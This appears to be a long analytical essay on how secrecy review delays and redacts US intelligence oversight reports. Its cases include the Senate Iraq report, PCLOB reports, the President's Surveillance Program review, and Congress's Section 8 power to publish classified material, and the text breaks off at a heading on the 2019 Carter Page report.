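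The evidence that writers censor themselves in anticipation of secrecy review is therefore weak. Most of it is the recollections of two men who helped write the report they were describing, and neither gives an example of a sentence that someone left out because they expected a reviewer to cut it. Comparing early drafts with the published text would be a better test. Zelikow said that the commission's earlier drafts contain more interpretation, but that there is probably no good record of who argued for removing it. Even complete drafts would not show what an author had decided against before starting to write.

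## Taking a draft through the agencies' review

An overseer sends its draft to every agency whose information appears in it. Each agency marks what it wants removed, the overseer disputes some of the marks, and the agencies return a final set of marks that determines what the public can read. This can take a few months. Some reports have waited for years, often for reasons other than slow reading by officials.

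### Three questions for each agency

The Justice Department's inspector general is a useful model because two holders of the office have described the process to Congress. Glenn Fine did so in June 2008, at a hearing on his report about interrogations that FBI agents had seen at Guantanamo Bay and in Afghanistan and Iraq. According to the hearing transcript, *City on the Hill or Prison on the Bay?* (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, 2008), his office finished a draft in October 2007 and sent it to the Justice Department, the FBI, the CIA and the Defense Department. The office asked them whether anything in the draft was factually wrong, classified, or otherwise too sensitive for the public.

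The inspector general can overrule a claim that a finding is inaccurate but not a classification marking, so an official who dislikes a finding has a reason to claim it is secret instead of disputing its accuracy. Asking about accuracy and classification separately makes this a little harder, because officials have to commit to one kind of objection.

Officials have the most discretion when they object that unclassified material is too sensitive to publish. In August 2014 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General published a report on national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand telephone, internet, financial and credit records from companies. The FBI had removed some passages as classified, others as "law enforcement sensitive" or "for official use only", and a few under legal privileges that protect lawyers' advice and internal deliberations. The President's Intelligence Advisory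 Board had also put an official-use marking on information about its companion oversight board. The Inspector General's office publicly disagreed with the board's markings and some of the FBI's privilege claims, but published the report without the disputed text.

In a footnote quoted by EFF, a digital rights group, the inspector general added that the FBI's sensitivity claims had "the effect of redacting information we believe is important to the public's understanding" of whether the FBI was following the rules. This is an unfavourable materiality statement, from which readers learn that something important is missing but not what it is.

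The office produced three versions of that report. The Justice Department and the FBI received the full classified text. Congress, the Director of National Intelligence and the Intelligence Oversight Board received a classified version without the passages that the FBI claimed were privileged as lawyers' advice or legal work. The public received the most heavily redacted version. The Inspector General Act does not authorize withholding information from Congress, but the FBI relied on privilege rather than on the Act.

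Michael Horowitz, a later inspector general, had the agencies do the classification review before the accuracy check. In 2019 he was finishing a report on the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. That September he gave the department and the FBI only his factual findings, so they could mark what was classified. He told a House committee that it was "ultimately up to them to decide" what to mark, although he might dispute the results. The Washington Examiner's *Horowitz lays out next steps in FISA report process* reports that he would then write the public report from what was left. In a letter to Congress on 24 October, quoted in Fox News' *Horowitz report on FISA abuses to have limited redactions*, he wrote that the agencies would check the report's accuracy and comment on it only after they had settled the markings.

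Officials using this order have to decide what is secret before they see the finished criticism, much as the agencies did with PCLOB's requests in 2014. The FBI could probably still guess many of Horowitz's conclusions from his facts. Working in this order also takes time. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ inspector general says report on alleged FISA abuses ‘nearing completion’* (2019) noted that the agencies had held the draft for more than a month when he wrote his letter. But Horowitz expected few redactions and saw no need for a separate classified version.

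### The slowest agency sets the date

When several agencies review a draft, the overseer has to wait for the last of them. The Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA returned Fine's report on interrogations in reasonable time, but the Defense Department kept telling his office that it was almost done. In January 2008, nearly three months after receiving the draft, it said it couldn't do the review because the paragraphs had no classification markings. The department could have seen in October that the markings were missing, and Fine's office had sent it the draft to find out what was classified.

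The office of an under secretary of defense and the department's inspector general then got involved, and someone new took over the job. The first response was still incomplete. The exchange took six months. Fine told the subcommittee that the department had not initially made "a good-faith effort", but he had no problem with the markings it eventually supplied. If he was right, most of the delay did not come from hard questions about secrecy.

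Fine could not impose a deadline, but he could keep asking, bring in more senior officials and tell readers who was responsible. He told readers this in the first footnote of the report's executive summary, and the subcommittee's chairman, William Delahunt, asked him about the footnote at the hearing. The report was public by 20 May 2008, when Leahy (2008) responded to it in *Comment Of Senator Patrick Leahy*.

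### Making officials explain their markings

Fine told the subcommittee that his office did not "simply accept" what agencies said was secret. It looked for the same information elsewhere, and often found that the government had already released it. The FBI once told him he could not publish something because it was classified, and he agreed. A week later an FBI employee said the same thing, and Fine asked why his office could not say it if the FBI could.

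He had also noticed that when the FBI gave the same report to two reviewers in turn, they marked different amounts as classified. A marking may therefore reflect one cautious person's guess, and it is reasonable to ask that person what harm publishing the sentence would do. Fine said his office pushed for explanations to make sure officials were not using secrecy to avoid embarrassment. Officials with a good reason lose little by giving it, and those without one may find it easier to withdraw the marking than to defend it.

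Fine's successors at the DOJ Office of the Inspector General later found evidence of the same inconsistency. In their 2013 audit, they identified several documents in which officials had marked unclassified information as classified, and many more with missing or incorrect markings. They blamed these errors partly on a "persistent misunderstanding" of the classification process. The audit covered the department's ordinary documents, not drafts of oversight reports, but the same rules apply to both.

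The Federation of American Scientists concluded from Fine's testimony that agencies will sometimes change their practices when challenged. It suggested giving inspectors general the regular job of questioning doubtful secrets, since they already work inside the agencies and have clearances.

Fine thought his office had been "pretty successful", but he gave no figures, and nobody else has counted how many markings it got officials to withdraw. The 2014 report shows that the office did not always succeed. Fine's position probably helped him with the Justice Department and the FBI, because he and they all answered to the Attorney General. But the Attorney General could also stop him from releasing a report or information in it. Fine knew of only one such case, a temporary delay in 1998. An inspector general arguing with the CIA or the Pentagon shares no superior with them below the President.

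### Bargaining over the Iraq report

The Senate Intelligence Committee had much more leverage than Fine when it reported on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons that preceded the 2003 invasion. In *Activities of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, Roberts (2004), the committee's chairman, told the Senate that members had received a working draft on 5 February 2004, after more than seven months of staff work. The CIA reviewed the report and proposed removing about half of it, according to news accounts that quoted Senate sources. On 17 June the committee complained publicly about "excessive redactions". After a month of negotiation, the CIA had cut its redactions to 16% of the words (National Security Archive, *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons*, 2004). The committee released the 511-page report on 9 July (PBS, *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence*,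 2004).

The two percentages are not strictly comparable. The 16% is a count of words, while the 50% is an estimate from unnamed people on one side of the dispute, and may refer to words, pages or something vaguer. The committee had also withheld some sections from the CIA until publication to stop the agency from leaking or spinning them first. These sections included the discussion of how the CIA had misled Secretary of State Colin Powell before his speech to the United Nations. They were blacked out in the July release while the CIA reviewed them, so some of the text was missing because of the committee's tactics. It is unclear whether the archive's 16% includes these sections.

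Still, the CIA agreed within a few weeks to release much of what it had first marked, so that material can't have been essential to protect. It may have asked for more cuts than it needed because it expected to bargain, or its reviewers may have marked everything they were unsure about. Some of the cuts that survived are also hard to explain. In the committee's two-page discussion of a British government paper on Iraq's weapons, the only sentence left was the one reporting that the British had published it.

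A CIA official told Time that the review was meant to protect sources and methods and "not to stifle criticism". The markings alone can't show whether this was true. The committee's Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman jointly signed the complaint about the redactions, which made it harder to dismiss as a partisan attack on the administration.

### Presidential Policy Directive 28

PCLOB's report on Presidential Policy Directive 28 took much longer to reach the public, although much of it needed no declassification. President Obama signed the directive in January 2014, after Snowden's leaks. It limited how intelligence agencies could use communications they collected in bulk, and gave foreigners some of the privacy protections that Americans had. The board unanimously adopted its report on 14 December 2016.

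Each paragraph of PCLOB's *Report to the President on the Implementation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* has its own classification marking. The document is Top Secret, but nearly every paragraph of the introduction begins with "(U)", for unclassified. The board could in principle have published those paragraphs on the day of the vote. In February 2017 Senator Ron Wyden asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to release them and to declassify the rest as soon as possible.

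The Trump administration instead refused to release any of the report, even with redactions. It cited executive privilege, as the ACLU described in July 2018. This is the President's claimed right to keep certain advice and internal communications confidential. The claim had some basis, because the board had addressed the report to the President, as the directive had invited it to do. But the claim covered unclassified paragraphs as well as classified ones, so a faster classification review would not have led to the report's release.

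The board released a redacted copy on 16 October 2018, 22 months after the vote, in response to the requests from Savage and the ACLU (Fogel, 2018, in *Document*). The report showed that the agencies had already been doing much of what the directive required. They also disagreed about which activities the directive covered, and the board warned that this could lead to "compliance traps".

The European Union had wanted this information for its annual review of Privacy Shield, an agreement that let American companies transfer Europeans' personal data to the United States. The European Commission had approved the agreement partly because of Obama's directive. The second annual review was already under way when the board released its report, according to *Secret Government Report Shows Gaping Holes in Privacy Protections From U.S. Surveillance* (Gorski, 2018).

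### The reports on Executive Order 12333

The board's studies of intelligence collection under Executive Order 12333 met more resistance from the agency under review. In 2015 the board chose two CIA counterterrorism activities for detailed examinations it called "deep dives". The first produced a report, dated 3 January 2017, on the CIA's use of financial data against the Islamic State group.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, filed a records request for the board's reports on the order. US law requires agencies to separate out and release the parts of a document that no exemption covers. In June 2019, after Cato appealed, the board sent a deep-dive report back to "the relevant agency" to ask whether any part could be released. In September the board relayed the agency's answer that it could not separate out any part and would release nothing. These dates come from the complaint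 in Cato's lawsuit (Cato Institute, 2021). The board gave its final refusal in November 2019, and the press reported it the following March.

Patrick Eddington, a research fellow at Cato, objected that the board was letting the organisation it audited decide what the board could distribute. A spokesperson for the board replied that it had only derivative authority and that the information belonged to the intelligence agencies. The spokesperson also said of the report that neither the previous board nor the current one had "any expectation that it would be unclassified" (Herchenroeder, 2020, *PCLOB Declines to Release Report on Surveillance-Related Order*). The board was right about the law, but it had evidently accepted from the start that this report would stay secret, whereas it had fought to publish the facts in its 2014 report on Section 702.

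The board ended its second deep dive without a formal report. Its executive director sent the CIA two staff documents, which the Senate Intelligence Committee received in March 2021. The next month, in a classified letter, committee members Wyden and Heinrich (2021) asked the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence to declassify the material quickly. They also asked for a review of the board's two other reports on the order.

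Ten months later, on 10 February 2022, the CIA released a redacted version of the first deep-dive report and the staff's recommendations from the second. It withheld the rest of the second review to protect "sensitive tradecraft methods and operational sources", according to the CIA's *Declassification of Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) Executive Order 12333* (2022).

The report that the Cato Institute could not get in 2019 was probably the one the CIA released in 2022. Cato believed that the unnamed agency was the CIA, and the board didn't announce that it had finished its second CIA review until January 2021. If so, the agency first said it could not release a single sentence, and then released a redacted report when two senators on its oversight committee asked. Some of the information may have become less sensitive as the campaign against the Islamic State wound down,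 which would explain why the CIA could release more in 2022. But that doesn't explain as well why it could release nothing in 2019.

The material from the second review shows that a release can leave basic facts in dispute. The senators wrote that the CIA had been collecting information in bulk outside the laws passed by Congress, and had hidden the full extent of this even from their committee. The CIA replied that it had kept both intelligence committees "fully and currently apprised". An unnamed official told the *New York Times* that members knew about the collection but not necessarily how the CIA would store or analyse the data. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press complained in *Federal privacy watchdog gets new leadership as CIA domestic surveillance concerns surface* that the published portion disclosed almost nothing about what the CIA was doing.

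Even the summaries of the recommendations differ. *Wyden and Heinrich*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, described "serious problems" with warrantless searches for Americans' information. In questions and answers prepared for the release, the CIA said the board and staff had advised it to clarify its reasons for some activities and to continue work on privacy and data retention.

### The President's Surveillance Program

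The longest wait was for a report that Congress itself had ordered. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised wiretapping without warrants and the bulk collection of data about calls and emails. Congress required a review in 2008, and inspectors general from the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence completed it in July 2009. The inspectors general sent the full report, which was entirely classified, to the relevant congressional committees and gave the public a separate unclassified summary.

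Snowden's leaks later led the government to declassify the basic facts of the programme. Savage took the opportunity to request the full report, then sued for it together with the *New York Times*, as he recounted in *A massive FOIA case that brought to light large amounts of information* (2016). The government released a redacted version in April 2015, nearly six years after the inspectors general had finished the report. The Associated Press' *U.S. releases 6-year-old NSA surveillance report* (2015) reported that this version added details about the secrecy surrounding the programme.

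As the lawsuit continued, the same agencies agreed in September 2015 to declassify more of the text, as the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Announces the Release of a Further-Declassified Version* confirmed. In January 2016 the office released its own first volume again, with a note listing the pages that had newly visible text. That edition of the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Report on the President’s Surveillance Program* (2009) also credits the lawsuit. The report was over six years old by then, and continued pressure from the plaintiffs is a more plausible explanation for the new release than a change in how dangerous those passages were between April and the following January.

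### Where the time went

| Report | Finished | First released | Months between | What prompted release | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee on Iraq intelligence | 5 February 2004 (working draft) | 9 July 2004, redacted | 5 | The committee's decision to publish | Committee revisions and negotiation with the CIA |
| Justice Department inspector general on FBI agents and interrogations | October 2007 (draft) | By 20 May 2008 | 7 | The inspector general's decision to publish | Slow review by the Defense Department |
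| Inspectors general on the President's Surveillance Program | July 2009 | April 2015, redacted; fuller versions in September 2015 and January 2016 | 69 | *New York Times* lawsuit | The agencies kept the whole report classified |
| PCLOB on Presidential Policy Directive 28 | 14 December 2016 | 16 October 2018, redacted | 22 | Records requests by Savage and the ACLU | The administration's claim of executive privilege |
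| PCLOB on CIA financial data | 3 January 2017 | 10 February 2022, redacted | 61 | Request from Wyden and Heinrich | The agency's refusal to release any part |
| PCLOB staff recommendations on a second CIA activity | January 2021 | 10 February 2022, redacted | About 12 | Request from Wyden and Heinrich | The CIA's review, which left the main section secret |

These reports are not typical. People wrote about most of them because the agencies had delayed or resisted. A report that passes review in six weeks attracts little attention, and one that nobody requests may never appear, so an average of the months would not show how long review usually takes. The first two rows also start from drafts, so they include time the overseers spent on their own revisions.

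Only Fine's report and perhaps the staff recommendations were delayed mainly by slow reading. The CIA took ten months to review the recommendations, in what it called an "expedited" review. A deadline would have helped with both documents. It would not have helped with the report on the President's directive, which was held up by a claim of privilege, and it might only have led to an earlier refusal for the report on financial data.

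PCLOB's work was also delayed because the board lost its quorum in January 2017, when two members left. According to board emails obtained by The Intercept, it could no longer start new projects, give agencies formal recommendations or send Congress its plans for declassifying information. The members had hurried to finish writing the reports on the directive and on financial data before this happened, but afterwards there was no functioning board to argue for their release. Four of the five seats were still empty in July 2018. The board had also planned to publish its general report on Executive Order 12333 by the end of 2016, but it approved one, unanimously, only after new members had arrived.

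A board with a quorum can also choose not to push for declassification. PCLOB completed its report on XKEYSCORE, the NSA search tool, in December 2020, and the whole text was classified. Board member Travis LeBlanc complained that the board should have tried to get as much of it declassified as possible, and EFF endorsed his criticism. LeBlanc's statement about the report, dated 12 March 2021, was public by the end of June, as emptywheel's *The Republican PCLOB Cover-Up of NSA’s XKEYSCORE Use* noted. The report came out much later, heavily redacted, and Savage (2024) wrote about it in *PCLOB Releases Its (Very Redacted) XKEYSCORE Study* more than three years after the board had finished. A member's criticisms are probably easier to clear than a technical description of the tool. Even so, LeBlanc got a lengthy statement through review in under four months, when the board had not asked the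 agencies to clear the report itself.

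## What an overseer can do when the agency refuses

LeBlanc complained that the board had not asked for more of the XKEYSCORE report to be made public. If the agency refuses such a request, an overseer can appeal to officials outside the agency, wait for an outsider to sue, or turn to Congress, which can order a release by law or publish the material itself. PCLOB and the inspectors general can use only the weaker of these routes.

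### Appeals inside the executive branch

PCLOB and inspectors general, like anyone who legitimately holds classified information, can challenge its classification, first with the agency and then before the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. They would be safer challenging the agency's original document than their own draft, because the procedure excludes texts that an author must submit for prepublication review.

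Challenges to classification usually fail. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senator's Challenge to War Powers Secrecy Blocked*, 167 of the 954 challenges in fiscal year 2016 overturned a classification at least in part, as did 58 of 721 the next year. These figures cover every kind of document, so they are only a rough guide to how often an oversight board would succeed in challenging a passage that an agency badly wants to keep secret.

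Members of Congress apparently can't use this procedure. Senator Chris Murphy was the first member to try, after the Trump administration classified its report to Congress on the 2020 killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Only "authorized holders" of classified information can bring a challenge, and his failed because of a dispute over whether a senator is one.

Outsiders can also appeal to the panel. According to the Congressional Research Service, any US citizen, permanent resident or organisation can ask an agency to review a particular document, and can appeal if it refuses. More than 1,200 appeals are already waiting, so the process is slow and suits historians better than people hoping to influence a vote in Congress.

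In 2004 several senators, including Wyden, objected that the committee had had no independent body to turn to when the CIA blacked out text in the Senate's Iraq report. Congress responded by giving the responsible committees and their members the right to ask the Public Interest Declassification Board for a review, but it did not give that right to PCLOB or inspectors general. The President appoints five of the board's nine members and congressional leaders appoint the other four. The board only makes recommendations, and the President decides.

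Wyden has tried to use it. When the Senate committee published two more reports on Iraq with redactions, he said he would seek further disclosure because he suspected that officials had classified some of the information to shield individuals from accountability (Federation of American Scientists, *Iraq Intelligence Reports Are Overclassified, Senators Say*). In 2008 he asked the board to review ten years of secret opinions by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (Federation of American Scientists, *Wyden Seeks Declassification of FISA Court Opinions*). The court had approved the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records in 2006, but the public learned of it only from Snowden's leaks in 2013.

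The board had more success in August 2021, when it recommended releasing records on the 9/11 attacks. Biden ordered a review within weeks, though victims' families were also pressing him to release the records. The summary of the President's Daily Briefs was still under review more than four years later.

### Lawsuits and laws

A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit lets a judge, who is outside the executive branch, read the disputed text in private and order the agency to release whatever it has no lawful ground to withhold. However, the Act exempts properly classified information, and judges usually defer to officials who predict harm from its release. The suit over the President's Surveillance Program produced new text because the agencies agreed to declassify more during the case.

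Overseers can't bring these suits themselves, because the Act gives the right to request records to any "person", a term that excludes federal agencies. PCLOB and inspectors general therefore depend on a journalist or an advocacy group that knows the report exists and can afford a lawyer.

A lawsuit sometimes gets information published when Congress has not. In May 1977 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence voted 9–8 to recommend that the Senate disclose the total intelligence budget (*Whether Disclosure of Funds for the Intelligence Activities of the United States*, 1977). Both chambers nonetheless voted several times against publishing such totals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending*. The CIA published one, $26.6 billion, in 1997 in response to a lawsuit by the Federation of American Scientists. Congress made annual disclosure mandatory in 2007.

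A law can also order officials to release a particular document. The intelligence authorisation act for 2022, for example, required the Director of National Intelligence to "appropriately" declassify information about the 9/11 attacks, wording that leaves the Director considerable discretion.

A fixed deadline leaves the government less discretion, but the government can still miss it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court issued its disputed opinion on Section 702 on 17 March 2026, and the law gave the government 180 days to publish it. The government missed the 13 September deadline, as Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. EPIC requested the opinion in October, received no answer, and sued for it on 24 November. The opinion had renewed the court's approval of the programme, so EPIC considered it the only legal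 document under which the surveillance could continue once Section 702 lapsed.

### The Church and Pike committees

Congress can also publish the material itself, and in 1975 both chambers clashed with the White House over doing so. Each had set up a temporary committee to investigate the intelligence agencies after newspapers reported that the CIA had spied on Americans.

The Senate committee led by Frank Church wrote a report on CIA plots to assassinate foreign leaders, and President Gerald Ford asked it not to publish. The Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate* lists the closed session that the Senate held on 20 November 1975 to discuss the report. The session ended without a vote, so the Senate avoided deciding whether the committee was entitled to publish, and the committee released the report the same day.

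The House committee, under Otis Pike, lost its dispute with the executive branch over what it could publish. In September 1975 it published a CIA summary from the eve of the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, including four words to which the agency objected, "and greater communications security". The words referred to the Egyptian army, and the CIA feared that Egypt would infer from them that the United States was monitoring its communications. President Ford demanded the committee's classified documents back and stopped sending new ones. To regain access, the committee agreed to withhold disputed material if the President personally certified that releasing it would harm national security, unless a court ruled otherwise.

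In January 1976 the committee voted 9–4 to publish its final report anyway. The full House then voted 246–124 to block the report until the President had cleared it. Within weeks somebody leaked the text to the television reporter Daniel Schorr, who passed it to the *Village Voice*. McGraw-Hill later sold it as a college book, *The Unexpurgated Pike Report* (House Select Committee on Intelligence, 1976).

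Pike's defeat shows why a committee might hesitate to take a dispute to its own chamber. Most members have not read the files, so they find it easier to trust the President's warning than to vote to release secrets they can't evaluate. Ford's response in September also showed that the committee depended on the people it was defying for documents, a weakness that no vote would have fixed.

### Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400

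The Senate argued over the same power a few months later, when it created its permanent intelligence committee. The first draft of Senate Resolution 400 let the committee disclose secrets over the President's objection if the full Senate agreed. One committee approved that draft 12–0, but another voted 5–4 to remove the power. Party leaders and other senators restored it in a compromise that passed 72–22 on 19 May 1976, according to Raiford's *To Create a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1976).

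The current version, which includes changes made in 2004, appears in the Congressional Record's *Rules of Procedure of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2017). It works like this:

1. Any member of the committee can demand a vote on publishing information the committee holds. The committee must meet to vote within five days, and a majority decides.
2. If the information is classified, came from the executive branch, and the executive branch wants it kept secret, the committee tells the Senate's majority and minority leaders about the vote. It consults them before notifying the President.
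3. The President has five days to object, personally and in writing. If he doesn't, the committee can publish.
4. If he does object, the committee can vote to refer the question to the full Senate. The two party leaders can also refer it, if they act together.
5. The committee's chairman reports the matter on the Senate's next day in session. On the fourth day in session after that, the Senate goes into closed session to debate it. The leaders can agree on an earlier date.
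6. The debate can last until the ninth day in session after the chairman's report. The Senate then votes immediately and in public, without further debate and without revealing the information. It can order publication, forbid it, or leave the final decision to the committee.

The first step is usually the hardest. The majority party has one more voting member on the committee than the minority, so a minority that wants to publish needs at least one majority member to vote with it. The consultation with party leaders in the second step dates from 2004. *A Closer Look at the Senate's Procedures for Releasing Classified Information*, a post on the congressional law blog Point of Order, suggests that the consultation was meant to let the leaders settle the matter before the President receives formal notice. It also gives the two leaders a chance to talk the committee out of publishing.

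The President's right to object covers only information that the executive branch submitted. The committee could therefore argue that it can publish its own findings by a simple vote, without notifying him. But most findings about an intelligence agency rest on that agency's documents, and the White House would surely say that the President's right to object covers those findings too.

### No Senate vote in fifty years

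The full Senate has apparently never voted under Section 8. The Anchorage Daily News reported in 2013 that nobody had used the provision since 1976, and Point of Order reached the same conclusion about Senate votes a year later. The Congressional Research Service's list of secret sessions supports them, because Section 8 requires a closed session before the vote and none of the Senate's closed sessions between 1976 and 2014 was for that purpose. No such vote has come to light since 2014, and one would be hard to miss because the Senate must hold it in public.

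Common Dreams (2014) did report one use of the rule, to release a document about the Bush administration's legal arguments for torture, but it didn't describe a Senate vote. If the committee voted to publish and the President did not object, the matter would have ended at the third step, so this report and the others may all be right. Bob Graham, who chaired the committee from 2001 to January 2003, told the Anchorage Daily News that the committee never voted to declassify anything in his time.

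In December 2002 the two intelligence committees finished a joint inquiry into the 9/11 attacks, which Graham had helped oversee. When the report came out the following July, the Bush administration kept 28 pages secret. Those pages dealt with support that the hijackers may have received inside the United States, including from people connected to the Saudi government. Graham asked the Senate committee to use its power to release more of the report.

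The committee's new chairman, Pat Roberts, and its senior Democrat, Jay Rockefeller, turned him down by letter that September, without a vote. Citing testimony from intelligence officials and their own review, they wrote that further release "could adversely affect ongoing counterterrorism efforts". The resolution would have entitled a member of the committee to a vote within five days, but Graham was no longer a member. He found the refusal especially hard to justify because he believed the joint inquiry had developed the material itself, not received it from the executive branch.

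The public got the pages, with some redactions, in July 2016, after the Obama administration reviewed them. They contained many unproven leads, some of which the 9/11 Commission had since examined. Thirteen years of secrecy had probably made the leads look more conclusive than they were.

### The House rule and the memos of 2018

The House has a similar rule. If the House Intelligence Committee votes that disclosure would be in the public interest, it notifies the President, who has five days to object in writing. If he objects, the committee can refer the matter to the House with a recommendation, and the House can debate it in secret. If the House doesn't approve the recommendation, the matter goes back to the committee. The House met in secret only four times between 1830 and 2014, and none of those sessions was held to settle one of these disputes.

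In early 2018 the committee used the first half of this procedure twice in eight days. Its Republican chairman, Devin Nunes, had a four-page memo accusing the FBI and the Justice Department of misleading the surveillance court to get permission to monitor Carter Page. On 29 January the Republican majority voted to publish the memo and against publishing the Democrats' reply. The FBI said publicly that it had "grave concerns" about facts the memo left out. But President Trump wanted the memo released and declassified it on 2 February, within the five days. The committee published it that day.

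Three days later the committee voted unanimously to publish the Democrats' ten-page reply. This time the White House counsel, Donald McGahn, wrote that the President was "inclined" to declassify the text but couldn't yet do so, because the Justice Department had identified sensitive passages in it. The committee could have tried to take the dispute to the full House. Instead, the Democrats negotiated redactions with the FBI, and the reply came out on 24 February with parts blacked out.

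The two memos described the same secret court applications, and the law enforcement agencies had concerns about both. The President overruled the agencies on the first memo and relied on their concerns about the second. The redactions in the second memo may still have been justified, since it was longer and more detailed. But for most of February the public had only one side's account of classified evidence. The majority had produced that result at the committee's first meeting, before the President acted.

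The House rule does not require a document to be fair. Readers had to wait almost two years, until Horowitz's report on the Page applications in December 2019, for an account by someone with no stake in the memos. The report identified 17 significant errors and omissions, which contradicted the Democrats' claim that the FBI had not left out material information. It also found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to seek the surveillance.

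### Whether an unused power matters

Even if Congress never votes to override the President, its power to do so might make agencies more cooperative. An agency that negotiates can protect the source it cares about most and give way on the rest, but if it refuses everything, it risks a committee publishing all of it. If so, the lack of votes could even be a sign that the threat works. Kate Martin, a civil liberties lawyer, described Section 8 to the Anchorage Daily News as one of the tools Congress has when negotiating a release.

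The argument holds only if agencies believe the committee might use the provision. That was hard to believe in 2013, when two of the committee's members, Wyden and the Republican Tom Coburn, told the newspaper they hadn't known the provision existed. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists said it wasn't part of the committee's "conscious tool kit". Wyden soon began threatening to use the provision, including over the committee's 2014 report on CIA detention.

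He did so again over the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. In June 2019 Senator Ron Wyden's office (2019) announced that he would invoke Section 8 if the Trump administration ignored a proposed law requiring an unclassified report on who had ordered the killing. Congress passed the law, and the administration classified the report. Wyden vowed to go ahead with the procedure, according to The Hill's *Bipartisan Senate Intel leaders push to declassify Khashoggi report*. The public saw an assessment only in February 2021, after Biden became President, and the change of administration explains the release better than Wyden's threat to the previous one does.

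The dispute over the 2026 surveillance opinion is a more recent test. On 30 April Senator Ron Wyden agreed to a 45-day extension of Section 702 after the committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, and its senior Democrat, Mark Warner, promised to ask for the opinion's release. The next day they wrote that they expected the government to publish it within 15 days. The government ignored the date, according to *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*. Officials had good reason to doubt that a vote would follow, because Cotton had just accused Wyden on the Senate floor of "distorting highly classified material in public".

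The best counterevidence is the Iraq report of 2004, when the CIA reduced its cuts from about half of the text to 16% within weeks. As in 2026, one party controlled the White House and the Senate, and the committee's leaders from both parties made the demand together. But in 2004 the committee was about to publish its own report, and releasing it with half the text blacked out would have embarrassed the CIA in an election year. In 2026 the committee's leaders were asking for someone else's document and had nothing ready to publish.

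It is also unclear how much of the CIA's retreat in 2004 was due to Section 8. PCLOB got more than 90% of its requests granted in 2014, even though it had no power to publish. An agency may give way because it fears bad publicity, wants to keep an overseer's goodwill, or has a weak case for secrecy. Section 8 probably helps a committee whose members are visibly united and prepared to vote. It did not help Graham, who had neither a seat on the committee nor the support of its leaders.

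### The Speech or Debate Clause

The Speech or Debate Clause still protects a single member who cannot win a committee vote. Prosecutors cannot charge a senator for reading a Top Secret document aloud on the Senate floor.

Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers in June 1971, at a late-night meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings. After a grand jury summoned one of his aides, the Supreme Court ruled in *Gravel* that the Speech or Debate Clause also protects aides when they help with work that would be protected if the member did it. The Court held that the clause did not cover Gravel's arrangement to publish the papers privately, because that was not part of the Senate's business. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), a libel case, it held that the clause did not cover a senator's newsletters and press releases. A senator who reveals a secret in a speech would therefore take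 a legal risk by posting the same text on a website.

The clause protects members from prosecutors and courts but not from their colleagues. Under Section 8, the Senate's ethics committee must investigate unauthorised disclosures of intelligence that the intelligence committee has decided to keep secret. If it finds a significant breach, it recommends a punishment, which can be censure, removal from the committee or expulsion from the Senate. Staff can lose their jobs. The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA's Biggest Backers* (2026) reports that when Cotton complained about Wyden in April 2026, he warned that "one of these days there are going to be some consequences", and that they might come while he was still chairman. Cotton could carry out this threat by seeking Wyden's removal from the committee.

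For a critic of the agencies, one disclosure might not be worth losing that seat, because the critic needs it to learn about the next abuse. Members also have a legitimate reason for restraint, since they too could expose a source without realising it.

Wyden has therefore worked within the rules. He warns the public in vague terms that a secret programme is worse than it looks, a practice observers call "the Wyden siren". On 3 June 2026, with a vote on Section 702 possible that week, he left a classified letter about the court's findings at the Senate's security office and urged every senator to read it (Wyden, 2026). Senators could vote with some knowledge of the opinion, but they could not tell constituents what they had read.

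### What remains for boards and inspectors general

Inspectors general and PCLOB members have no equivalent of the Speech or Debate Clause. If they published a classified paragraph without permission, they could lose their clearances and jobs and be prosecuted. They can't vote to release secrets, and no law lets them demand that a committee do so.

Overseers can still give their full reports to the intelligence committees, and any member of the Senate committee could demand a vote on publishing the disputed passages. The President could object, since the text would have come from the executive branch, but an agency's refusal would no longer be enough to block publication. In 2021, when Wyden and Heinrich wanted PCLOB's work on the CIA released, they wrote to the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence instead of demanding a vote.

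## How a reader can judge a redacted oversight report

Most people who read an oversight report have no security clearance, so they get a text with parts blacked out and have to decide how far to trust the rest. They can't see what the agencies removed, but the published version usually contains some evidence of how much the missing material mattered.

### Five questions about the cuts

1. Does the text show where each cut falls? A black bar in the middle of a sentence shows roughly how much is missing and which claim it belonged to. Material left in a secret annex, or never written down, leaves no such trace.
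2. Does each cut come with a reason? The rules limit what officials can call classified, but "too sensitive" can mean almost anything. Agencies that release records under the Freedom of Information Act generally have to mark each deletion with the exemption they rely on, but an oversight report may have one explanation for every cut.
3. Does the overseer say whether the cuts affected its conclusions? The overseer has read the full text, so its word is worth more than an outsider's guess. Silence on this point is not reassuring, because it may only mean that nobody thought to comment.
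4. Do the cuts fall on methods or on findings of fault? Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, so black bars over who broke a rule, and when, deserve more suspicion than black bars over how a wiretap works. One sentence often contains both, which limits how much a reader can infer.
5. How long did the review take, and did the markings change along the way? A long review may reflect hard bargaining or an official who left the draft in a drawer, and a short one may mean that the overseer accepted every cut. Markings that officials later withdrew are better evidence than the number of months.

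### The 2019 report on the surveillance of Carter Page

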